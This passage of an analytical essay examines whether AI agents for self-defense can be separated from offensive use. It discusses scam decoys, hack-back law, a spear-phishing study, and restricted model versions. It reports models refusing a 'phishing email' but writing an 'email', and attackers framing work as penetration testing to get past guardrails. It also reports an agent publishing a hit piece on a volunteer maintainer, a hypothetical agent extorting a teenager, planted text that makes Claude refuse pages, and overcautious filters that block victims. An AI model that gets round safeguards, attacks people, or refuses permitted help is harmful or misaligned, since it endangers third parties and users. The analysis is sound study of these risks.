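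The British phone company O2 made Daisy, an AI character that wastes scammers' time on the phone. Such a decoy has to hold a stranger's attention and keep up a false identity, and a romance swindler needs the same skills. Lenny, a bot that plays recordings, can do little else, but a conversational decoy could also be used to call pensioners and defraud them. It stays defensive as long as it only answers calls. If no customer uses its number, few honest people will reach it. On someone's own phone, it would sometimes waste the time of legitimate callers, such as a nurse or a courier.

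A decoy works by raising the swindler's costs. If he pays his callers $6 an hour, half an hour with a decoy costs him $3, which adds up if many people have one. But if his callers are AI systems too, the decoy wastes no one's time and costs him almost nothing.

Trackers record what people look at across many websites. An agent can block them, or it can visit random pages to make the record useless. A dishonest website owner could use a program that makes random visits to collect money from advertisers who pay per visit. Even an honest user's false clicks might cost money to an advertiser who never tracked her. It also matters whom the agent misleads. A company that watches someone without her agreement has little right to accurate data about her, but a lender who asks for her salary on an application has a right to the true figure, so an agent that makes one up is committing fraud for her.

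An agent that breaks into a scammer's server and wipes it needs the same knowledge and tools as an attacker and takes the same action. Only the target distinguishes this from a crime, and the target is what a defender is most likely to get wrong. Criminals often work from hijacked computers, so the server may belong to a dentist who keeps her appointments on it. The agent could instead send its evidence to the company that hosts the server, which can disconnect it without breaking into anything.

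### What the law says about active defense

Active defense acts on the attacker or the attacker's systems instead of only blocking the attack. A decoy like Daisy already counts, because it uses up the scammer's time. American law draws its most important line further along, at unauthorized access to a computer. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) explains that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bars such access and lets anyone who suffers damage or loss sue the intruder. The act exempts the lawful activities of law enforcement and some other government agencies, but it has no exception for victims, so a company may not hack back the criminals who hacked it.

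A user also could not easily blame her agent if it broke into a scammer's server. If a court applied the reasoning from Amazon's case against Perplexity, it would treat the agent as her tool and her as the intruder.

Congress has considered giving victims more freedom. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have allowed some measures outside a victim's own network, failed. More recent bills would bring back letters of marque, the licenses with which governments once let private ships capture enemy vessels. Representative David Schweikert introduced one of them, the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, in August 2025. His office's *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025) describes the people the bill would license as cyber operators, but the bill would go well beyond cyber operations. It would let the president commission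 "privately armed and equipped persons" to seize people and property outside the United States, using all means reasonably necessary. In June 2026 the tracking site wtfvote.us still listed the bill as waiting in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, with no recorded vote.

Senator Mike Lee introduced a similar bill in July 2026, limited to online operations. According to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*, its privateers could keep a percentage of what they seized. The bill is meant to recover money that scammers have already taken, which no filter can do. Jervis recognized the same motive in states. Even a peaceful state may want offensive weapons to win back lost territory, or because its enemy will stop only after losing something itself.

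The history of privateering suggests that people licensed to attack some targets may also attack others. President James Madison issued more than 500 letters of marque during the War of 1812, and KSL notes that many privateers also engaged in piracy, especially in peacetime. Some people who had learned to capture ships for a living kept doing it after their licenses ended.

On 12 August 2026 President Trump allowed a more cautious form of private hacking. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a program in which approved American companies may spy on foreign criminal groups' computers or disrupt them. An official from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security must both approve every operation in writing. A company must stop if it finds that it has hit a computer that belongs to an American or is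 in the United States. It may also have to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

These rules are an attempt to distinguish the operations from crimes by their targets, since nothing else about them differs. The distinction depends on slow human work such as choosing targets, consulting other agencies and reviewing plans. Even so, a company could attack a state by mistake, because officials are to assume that a foreign group isn't part of a government unless they have clear intelligence that it is. A personal agent that struck back within seconds would have none of these checks.

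Even the companies may not be safe from lawsuits. WUWM's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) points out that the memorandum doesn't change the anti-hacking laws. The memorandum relies on reading the exception for law enforcement to include private companies that act for the government. Hardy's *Missed the Marque* (2026) says that no court has tested that reading and describes Lee's bill as making no progress. Cooley adds that an American contract gives a company no protection under the laws of the country where it breaks into a server. If vetted companies with federal supervision face these risks, a private person whose agent retaliated would face more risk with less help.

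### One model on both sides of a phishing test

An older experiment shows how closely the abilities to write and detect scams can be linked. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested AI on spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person. They recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of phishing email. They then counted who clicked the link.

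For the AI emails, a tool built on GPT-4o searched the web for each person and wrote a profile. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email to fit the profile. In one of the two AI groups, a human could correct the profile or the email before it went out.

| Emails | People who clicked | Time per email | Estimated profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
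| Ordinary spam | 12% | 15 minutes | −$33 |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 minutes | −$31 |
| Written by AI | 54% | 1 minute | $66 |
| Written by AI, corrected by a human | 56% | 4.4 minutes | $7 |

The profits are rough estimates. Heiding and colleagues subtracted an average American wage for the phisher's time and assumed that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a theft of $136. They took the percentage from honest online marketing because they found no credible figure for fraud. They also left out the work of turning a click into money. With a low enough percentage, even the AI emails lose money at American wages.

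The comparison with experts is also less even than it looks. The experts wrote one invitation to a research project and sent it to their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate email to each person. The single invitation suited a group of university people, but Heiding and colleagues doubt it would work on a larger and more varied group. Each group had only about 25 people, too few to detect small differences between them. The best evidence from the experiment is about time and money. Doing the research and writing by hand took about 34 minutes per target, while the AI did both for about four cents.

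Heiding and colleagues then tested the same Claude model as a filter, asking it how suspicious each of 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones was. It caught 97.25 percent of the phishing, including all nine emails by human experts, and flagged none of the legitimate emails. It had written about a hundred of the phishing emails itself. Oddly, it did worst on everyday phishing from online databases, catching only 81 percent, so nearly all of the roughly ten emails it missed must have been of this kind.

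The test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. A detector that wrongly flags one legitimate email in ten would still have about a 15 percent chance of flagging none of the 18. Still, the result is good evidence that the knowledge needed for attack can't be separated from the knowledge needed for defense, since the same model wrote emails that more than half of its targets clicked on and recognized such emails as suspicious.

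The companies' safeguards didn't separate the two uses either. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the researchers asked for an "email", and no model refused to research a target. Heiding and colleagues explain that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in what its sender intends. A model that refused to write any email that might be phishing would also refuse to write one inviting a student to a real research project.

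They concluded that language models help attackers much more than defenders, but their figures allow a more hopeful reading. On their middle estimate, each AI email brought in about $1.72 and cost five cents to send. If every recipient had a detector that let only 2.75 percent of such emails through, revenue would fall below five cents an email, and the phisher would lose money even before counting his time. Jervis's other condition, an advantage for the defense, might then be met even though both sides used the same model. This assumes that everyone has the detector and pays attention to it, and that attackers don't rewrite their emails until they pass.

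Models missed more of the scams in Lu and Butler's newer test, although it used text messages instead of emails and the two results aren't directly comparable. Some research on attacks has shifted from measuring clicks to measuring how suspicious a message looks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) takes it as established that personalized phishing generally works better than untargeted phishing. One group of participants rates AI-written emails for suspiciousness and another rates real phishing emails from an industry database, with honest emails mixed in for both. The study avoids measuring success on the intended targets because doing so raises serious ethical concerns. Such ratings can show how convincing an email looks to a reader in a study, but they are a poor guide to how many people it would fool during a normal busy day.

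### The same abilities behind different safeguards

AI companies now deal with the overlap between defensive and offensive capability by selling versions of a model with different safeguards, meaning the training, filters and access rules that stop a model from using abilities it has. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. Customers of a more restricted version can't get certain kinds of help, but the model still has the abilities.

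These restrictions are hard to impose without also obstructing defenders. A programmer who wants to protect her software may ask a model to fix its flaws, which is essentially the request that reportedly got officials around Fable's safeguards. The model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker could use the same information. Access rules avoid some of this difficulty by restricting who can use the model instead of what they can request, but an established security company can prove its identity more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small program.

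ARTEX, a tool that automates penetration testing, shows how little it may take to use a defensive tool for attack. In penetration testing, experts break into a client's systems with permission to find weak points. The developer of ARTEX published it for free in the summer of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that by November the FBI had warned that criminals and others were using it against banks, governments, hospitals and many other organizations. Attackers took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In some intrusions, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

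Only the client's permission separates a penetration test from a break-in, and software cannot reliably check for it. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so its users connect it to an outside one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. According to the FBI, attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable, fairly cheap and had no visible guardrails when users described the work as penetration testing.

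The developer denied any part in the attacks and took the tool down in October, but other people had already copied it. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, quotes the FBI's warning that it "continues to proliferate" through copies, adapted versions and a commercial edition. The reported victims were organizations rather than private people, but a personal agent published with its code could spread in the same way, and its developer couldn't recall the copies after deciding it was too dangerous to share.

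### Stun guns and body armor

One way to reduce the danger of physical weapons is to make them less harmful. In *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016), the US Supreme Court rejected the reasons a Massachusetts court had given for upholding a ban on stun guns, and repeated that the Second Amendment extends to bearable arms that did not exist when it was written. The ruling did not establish that every restriction on stun guns is invalid, so *Where's My EMP Rifle?*, an opinion piece on the gun-rights site AmmoLand, overstates it by saying the Court "blessed" them.

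A stun gun can serve a robber as well as someone defending themselves, but it limits the harm either is likely to do. A decoy like Daisy also limits harm. Someone it talks to by mistake loses half an hour, whereas an agent that wipes the wrong server may destroy a business. For defenses that sometimes hit the wrong target, the worst likely mistake may matter more than whether they count as active.

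Body armor comes closer to being purely defensive because it only protects its wearer, yet New York still restricts it. There is a reasonable case for the restriction, since a vest makes a gunman harder to stop and his attack more dangerous. Swindlers could use protective software in a similar way. An agent that recognized decoys would help them avoid Daisy, and one that screened their calls might spot an undercover investigator. But a good filter would mostly save a swindler time, which is a much weaker effect than a vest has and a poor reason to keep filters from everyone else.

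Armor also matters to the constitutional argument. AmmoLand quotes the founding-era definition of arms that the Supreme Court used in *Heller*, which includes "armour of defence" as well as weapons. Open Source Defense wants AI treated like a gun, but given this definition, it might do better to compare a scam filter to a bulletproof vest. A court would still have to accept that a program on a phone is something a person wears or carries, and New York's body armor law shows that legislatures sometimes restrict even purely protective equipment.

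A third way to limit the danger is to restrict where a machine can operate. Szymanski (2021), in *"Gunba Control"*, considers how the Second Amendment might apply to a defensive drone outside a house, an armed robot dog in public and an armed robot that never leaves its owner's home. He concludes that the robot in the home could conceivably be protected. Like Jervis's fort, it threatens only people who come to it, although that includes guests and children. An AI agent is similarly confined if it has access to its user's inbox but no permission to send anything.

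The AmmoLand article is mainly about an imaginary rifle that would disable hostile robots with an electromagnetic pulse. It considers the objection that such a rifle could bring down aircraft or damage the power grid, and argues that the state should punish people who do these things rather than ban the rifle. The law treats most useful but dangerous objects this way, and people don't expect a kitchen knife, for example, to be designed so that it can't stab anyone.

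Punishment works much better against people whom the police can find. Someone who fires at a plane from his garden will probably face trial, but a swindler in another country who turns a personal agent against strangers probably won't. The difficulty of reaching such people is one reason the White House wants private companies to hack them. People who want AI to be as freely available as knives therefore need a reason other than punishment to expect its owners to behave.

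### Safeguards and the people who can remove them

This suggests that developers can't separate defensive abilities from offensive ones, and can only use safeguards to allow defensive actions and block offensive ones. The owner of an open-weight model can remove those safeguards. If so, premise 7 holds for agents that a company restricts and fails for agents that people fully control. That would be a problem for the self-defense argument, because Kapoor and colleagues think that truly loyal agents will probably need open-weight models.

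The claim about abilities is mostly right, but it is too sweeping for simple tools. A program that only scores messages can't write to anybody. A better protector should also explain its evidence, call the bank and follow a suspicious friendship for six weeks, but each of these jobs requires a more general model, which is easier to put to other uses.

The claim about actions holds for an agent that stays within its user's own accounts, since labeling a text or delaying a payment doesn't resemble an attack. But it fails for much of what an agent sends out. A university and a thief may send the same invitation to a research project, word for word. To tell them apart, a safeguard has to check things outside the message, such as where the link leads or how many strangers are receiving it. A company that runs agents for many customers is well placed to do this. A safeguard on one person's own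 computer has less information, and the person can switch it off.

Safeguards also serve two purposes that the thesis treats as one. They can keep an honest user's agent from harming others after a prompt injection or a mistake, and they can keep a dishonest user from harming people on purpose. An agent without permission to send email can't send phishing emails, even if an attacker manipulates it. Its owner could grant the permission at any time, but an honest owner has no reason to want her agent to attack people, so her ability to remove the safeguard isn't alarming.

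The thesis does hold for a dishonest owner, who can retrain an open model, leave out the filters and give the agent every permission it needs. But he would gain little from starting with someone's scam filter when he can already connect a hacking tool to a cheap model that complies with harmful requests. A new agent adds danger only to the extent that people can do more harm with it than they already could without it. For a filter built on a model that has been freely available for years, the added danger is probably close to zero.

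This suggests that defense and offense can be separated by how capable the model is, a possibility the thesis leaves out. Llama 3.3, the best detector in Lu and Butler's test, was already old by 2026, so protecting people from ordinary fraud evidently doesn't require the most powerful hacking model. Developers could build filters and warning systems on models that are good enough to recognize a fraud but too weak to offer a criminal anything new. It would then matter much less who could remove the safeguards.

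The gap might close. If attackers keep improving, as Gwern expects, an older filter will miss more of their scams. Defending a computer against newly discovered flaws may also require a model that can find them, which is the ability that makes Mythos dangerous. Any model strong enough for that work may therefore also be strong enough to attack with.

Some safeguards are in other people's systems, so a swindler who has removed every restriction from his own model still has to get past them. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a phisher has to buy a new web domain for about every 100 emails, since spam filters start blocking a domain that sends too many. At a dollar per domain, this adds only a cent per email, but providers could make it cost more. A bank can delay a large first payment to a stranger, and a hosting company can disconnect a server that imitates the bank's website.

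People with open-weight agents therefore avoid the limits that a hosting company would place on what their agents attempt, but they still face outside limits on what their agents can achieve. Whether anyone should limit what an agent attempts, and who should do it, is a question about the agent's loyalty as much as its abilities. The question is more urgent for a model that can break into a stranger's computer than for an old one that sorts its owner's mail.

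## Limits on loyalty: what an agent should refuse its own user

Premise 7 depends on both what agents can do and what they are willing to do. A swindler's agent may be able to phone a thousand pensioners, but it harms none of them if it refuses. This is awkward for the self-defense argument, according to which agents should serve their users and no competing party.

Loyalty describes how an agent behaves toward its user, so knowing that an agent is loyal does not tell us how its user treats other people. An agent that serves only its user will protect a pensioner who owns it, but it would help a swindler rob her if he owned it instead. If everyone has a right to such an agent, that right extends to swindlers.

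In a Hacker News discussion of Gwern's essay, a reader asked whether someone could train a guardian angel to imitate a successful scammer. Someone replied that this followed from the design, which would amplify a scammer's scamming and presumably also a potential victim's ability to avoid scams. They added that one person's scam is another's attractive opportunity, and that fixing values centrally for everyone would only reproduce today's chatbots. This is a fair point about a pushy advertisement, but it doesn't help with a caller who pretends to be a bank, because even the caller knows that he is lying.

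### Leaving ethics to the user

Gwern accepts that the developer of a guardian angel (GA) should not police its user, writing that "the principal's ethics are not the GA-developer's problem". The remark comes from a passage against brand safety, the practice of keeping a product inoffensive to protect its maker's reputation. He thinks a guardian angel must be able to say what its user would say, even if that is profane or heretical, because the user learns to distrust the imitation wherever the company has softened it.

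He also argues, from what he calls mental sovereignty, that a guardian angel should not steer its user in any way that doesn't come from the user. He accepts that company rules may be appropriate, particularly in very powerful systems that everyone uses, but he wants people to be free from such pressure when they use their own private agents.

These are good reasons for leaving people alone with their thoughts. Nobody expects the maker of a diary to stop its owner from writing cruel things about her sister. But these reasons support much less freedom once the agent contacts someone else. An agent that refuses to phone a stranger and pretend to be his bank hasn't tried to change its user's mind.

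A rule that gave users complete freedom in private and limited only what their agents do to third parties would be hard to enforce, because a user could ask for a phishing email as a private exercise and then send it himself. Gwern, who doesn't make this distinction, also says that a guardian angel could emulate people other than its user. This might help a woman rehearse a difficult conversation with her brother, but it might also help a swindler practice impersonating someone's grandson.

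His plan for security also makes later supervision difficult. If the agent runs on servers that even the company can't inspect, the company can't watch for fraud. Any limits would have to be built into the agent from the start.

### Loyal within the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes the main alternative, agents that are loyal to their users but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so benefits the user. A henchman may still obey most laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't stop his car. But it obeys only because getting caught would be bad for its user, so it stops obeying when it is unlikely to get caught.

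The law already limits the loyalty of human agents. An employee has no duty to follow an illegal order, and she can't escape responsibility by saying that her boss gave it. This makes crime harder to organize. A swindler who wants ten people to make scam calls has to find ten who will risk prison, and any of them might testify against him.

AI agents would remove this obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an AI henchman would not trade evidence for a lighter sentence, and its user might be able to erase its memory. It could also hide its crimes from the user, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them.

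In one of their invented cases, criminals tell an agent to find people in a chat group who have just made money on cryptocurrency, and to extort them. A 16-year-old boy posts a picture of his account, which has grown from $1,000 to more than $100,000. The agent buys data that connects his anonymous email address to his real name, and collects contact details for hundreds of people he knows. It then fabricates humiliating pictures of him and threatens to send them to all of those people unless he pays within 24 hours. He sends $90,000, and the criminals never had to choose him, learn his name or write to him.

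O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect competition to produce law-following agents. Most people would be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously hurt someone, but many might not mind if it cut a few legal corners for them. A company whose agent refused would then lose customers to one whose agent complied. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to require law-following design in at least some settings.

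Governments usually enforce the law by punishing people who break it. O'Keefe and colleagues support holding people liable for what their agents do, but they think the design of agents can help where liability is weak. They borrow an argument from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who compares rules built into software to speed bumps. Speed bumps slow even drivers the police would never catch. Similarly, an agent that refuses to make fraudulent calls would stop a swindler in a country whose courts ignore him, at least until he found an agent willing to make them.

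They are unsure which laws agents should follow, though they think the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law matter most, and they would consider letting an agent take some legal risks. They think the case for requiring law-following agents is strongest in government, where officials often have immunity from lawsuits. They are unsure when it holds elsewhere, so it remains open whether the law should require the same of a personal agent, such as one that reads a pensioner's mail. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) doesn't claim that they reached a consensus.

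### Who sets the limits

Limits also raise Kapoor and colleagues' worry that companies will use safeguards to control their customers. An agent might refuse to compare prices on a rival's website and call this a safety measure. Limits based on law partly answer this worry. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a democratic society, laws are more legitimate than values a company chooses, because voters can change the laws. A retailer could still write its own terms of service, but breaking those terms is not usually a crime.

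Requiring an agent to obey every law is less attractive when the state is the attacker, because it would weaken the agent against one of the threats for which people most need an agent of their own. Hotz wanted his AI to protect him from intelligence agencies. A government, even a democratic one, could make it a crime for people to hide their messages from the police, and a law-following agent would then be little help to them.

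A short list of forbidden acts would avoid much of this problem. An agent could refuse to defraud people, threaten them or break into their computers, and still help its user read a banned newspaper. Nearly every legal system prohibits fraud and extortion, so such a list would depend little on the user's government. This fits O'Keefe and colleagues' emphasis on the central parts of the law, though someone would still have to write the list.

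The law also allows some actions that may be harmless when a human does them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes. A person who calls a small town's office to complain is exercising a right. If her agent calls every thirty seconds for a week, nobody else can get through. Because each call is the same, the agent would need a limit on how often it may call rather than on what it may say.

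### Attackers who will have such agents anyway

People who oppose limits often reply that attackers will get agents without limits anyway. Gwern also expects this. He writes that open-weight models have historically been 6 to 12 months behind proprietary ones, so they will catch up fairly quickly and attackers around the world will use them. He cites no measurement of this lag, and the lag in the particular skills a scammer needs may differ from the lag in general ability.

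Even if he is right about the lag, the lag shows only that refusals can't keep an ability from determined criminals for long. Criminals who can choose their model will choose one that complies, as the users of ARTEX did. But much harm comes from less organized people. A man who wants to frighten his former girlfriend, for example, will probably use whatever agent is on his phone.

Kapoor and colleagues warn that current methods of restricting models constrain most ordinary users but don't withstand a skilled attack. Many stalkers and abusive husbands are ordinary users, so these methods might still prevent a good deal of harm.

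The need for self-defense doesn't imply that victims need agents without limits. If a swindler's agent is willing to lie to anyone, his target needs an agent that recognizes lies. Having an agent that is willing to lie to her neighbors doesn't make her safer. She might want her agent to break into the swindler's computer and get her money back, but it could easily attack the wrong one.

The lag between open models and the newest ones may even be a reason for Gwern to want limits on loyalty. He expects guardian angels to keep up with attackers partly because their developers will regularly upgrade the underlying model. Honest people are 6 to 12 months ahead if their agents use the newest models and attackers have to use open ones. They would lose that lead if agents using the newest models worked just as loyally for attackers.

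### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent harmed Scott Shambaugh, who had done nothing to its user except turn down the agent's work. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small change to make the program faster. According to Willison (2026), the change was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed the request. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* explains that the project required human contributors.

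The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. It had searched his past work on the project to accuse him of hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The post also accused him of "gatekeeping" and said he had rejected the code only because he had decided AI agents weren't welcome, as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

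The agent's owner later came forward anonymously. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the owner described the agent as a social experiment to see whether AI could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. When the agent reported comments on its work, the owner usually told it to answer them without asking first.

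The agent also had a personality file, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not back down and support free speech. Shambaugh found no sign of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The file even included instructions, in coarser words, not to be obnoxious or leak private information, but allowed everything else. The agent had permission to edit the file, so it may have written part of it.

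Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without its owner's direction. Part of his evidence is that the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the account was active day and night. He gives a 20 percent chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent. These are one person's estimates, and much of the evidence comes from an anonymous owner with a reason to play down their part.

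An agent that refused to smear people could have prevented the attack if the owner ordered it, but if the agent acted alone, there was no order to refuse. The attack didn't serve the owner, who wanted to find out whether an agent could contribute useful code, so too much loyalty is a poor explanation for what happened. The agent pursued a task its owner had given it and attacked someone who was in the way.

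A law-following agent might have done better, because its limits would cover everything it did, including things nobody had asked for. But it could still have published much of the post. Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, and any false statements about what he had done could support that claim. But calling someone a gatekeeper is probably just an opinion, and American law protects harsh opinions, so an agent limited only by the law could still insult volunteers repeatedly.

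A simpler rule would have let the agent draft posts but required its owner's approval before it published anything about a named person. A reader of Shambaugh's blog who builds such software suggested a similar rule, which would have kept the post as a draft until the owner approved it. An owner who tells an agent not to ask questions might approve posts without reading them, or turn the rule off. But many careless owners would leave it on, and an owner who approved an attack could no longer say that the agent acted alone.

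Shambaugh wants rules that make owners liable and let people trace an agent to its owner. Liability does little good if nobody knows whom to sue. A mistake by the technology magazine Ars Technica shows why tracing matters. One of its reporters used AI while writing about the attack, and the article included invented quotations from Shambaugh. Readers knew whom to blame, and the magazine and the reporter apologized. The agent also posted an apology, but it left the attack online, and its owner kept it running for six days afterwards.

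### Refusals that leave victims without help

After the attack, Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research and interpret it. He reports in another post about the case that their safety filters often ended the conversation immediately, and he thought the subject might be too sensitive for them. Two of his readers had another explanation, at least for Anthropic's Claude. They said people had filled the agent's web pages with a piece of text that makes Claude refuse to continue when it opens them.

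If the readers are right, the people who posted the text were trying to stop the agent and also made it harder for its victim to investigate. A scammer could do the same on purpose by putting the text at the bottom of a phishing email. An agent based on Claude might then refuse to read the email, and its user would have to judge it alone. The profanity that stopped some models from judging the Turkish scam calls had a similar effect.

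Victims are especially likely to be refused, because their requests contain the attack. Someone who has received a threat has to show it to her agent to get advice, just as a programmer has to ask about security flaws to get them fixed. A filter that blocks requests for mentioning threats or flaws will stop both of them, while a careful attacker can often avoid it.

Basing an agent's limits on what it does to other people avoids some needless refusals. An agent has no reason to refuse to read a threat, whoever wrote it, because reading it harms nobody, but sending one can harm the recipient. This distinction would have let a chatbot help Shambaugh with his research without letting an agent publish the attack on him. It is less useful when the user wants information that could itself be dangerous.

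### Finding out where a person lives

Suppose a woman has left a violent partner and hears that he has moved. She asks her agent to find his new address so that she can avoid his street and warn her children's school if he lives nearby. Another user, a man whose partner has left him, asks his agent to find her new address. He says she is violent, he is afraid of her, and he wants to warn his children's school.

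An unconditionally loyal agent would run the search for both of them. O'Keefe and colleagues list finding a target's whereabouts among the things stalkers might use agents for. But a law-following agent might also run the search for both of them, because looking up an address is often legal. The man's search is part of a crime because of what he means to do with the result. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that ideas such as intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI systems. Here the agent would also have to work out its user's intent after hearing only one side.

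It could ask for proof, such as a court order, but a stalker might forge one, and a frightened woman might not have one yet. An agent that has read its user's mail for years has better evidence. The man's old messages may contain threats, or replies in which his partner begs him to leave her alone. An agent loyal without limits would not use this evidence against him. A guardian angel might not recognize it as evidence, because if the man sincerely believes that he is the victim, an agent trained to share his values and beliefs may believe it too.

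The agent could instead weigh the consequences for everyone who might make the same request. Let *s* be the share of these people who are dangerous, *B* the average benefit of giving the address to someone who is really afraid, and *H* the average harm of giving it to someone dangerous. Giving the address does more good than harm if (1 − *s*)*B* > *sH*, that is, if *s* < *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm is 50 times the benefit, the agent should refuse if more than about 2 percent of the people asking are dangerous.

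Nobody knows the true share, but the agent can learn something about *B* and *H*. If the address appears in an ordinary web search, refusing prevents little harm. If the other person has moved secretly and removed their details from public websites, finding them could do a great deal of harm. Hiding is also some evidence that the person fears the user, but it isn't conclusive, because a violent man may also hide to avoid the police.

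The benefit depends on what else the agent can do. The woman mainly needs to know whether her former partner is near the places she goes, so her agent could tell her that without giving her his address. This would be risky if she could ask about any place. If each yes-or-no answer ruled out half of the remaining homes, she could find one home among a million with twenty answers. The agent would have to limit its answers to a few fixed places, such as her home and the school. Even then, a stalker could learn that his former partner still lived nearby.

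Other kinds of help are much safer. The agent can keep a record of threats, help her apply for a protective order, plan different routes to work, and get her own address removed from the websites of companies that sell personal data. Shambaugh had removed his details from such sites before an AI agent attacked him, and he thinks this is partly why he was well prepared. A stalker gains little from hiding his own address. He might apply for a protective order under false pretenses, but a court, unlike his agent, can hear from the other person before deciding.

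The agent should therefore usually refuse to find someone who appears to be hiding from its user, and offer safer help instead. It need not report the user to the police, since law-following agents, as O'Keefe and colleagues describe them, only have to refuse. An agent that reported its user whenever his messages looked suspicious would sometimes report innocent people, and few people would trust it with their mail.

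This policy will fail some people. Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order, but the police did not enforce it. For a woman in her position, the safer help may not be enough, and she may need the address. The agent's refusal isn't as bad as what Huemer's accomplice does, because she can still search for the address herself or hire an investigator. But she needs to know that the agent has refused. If it pretends to search and says it found nothing, she may waste days before she tries anyone else.
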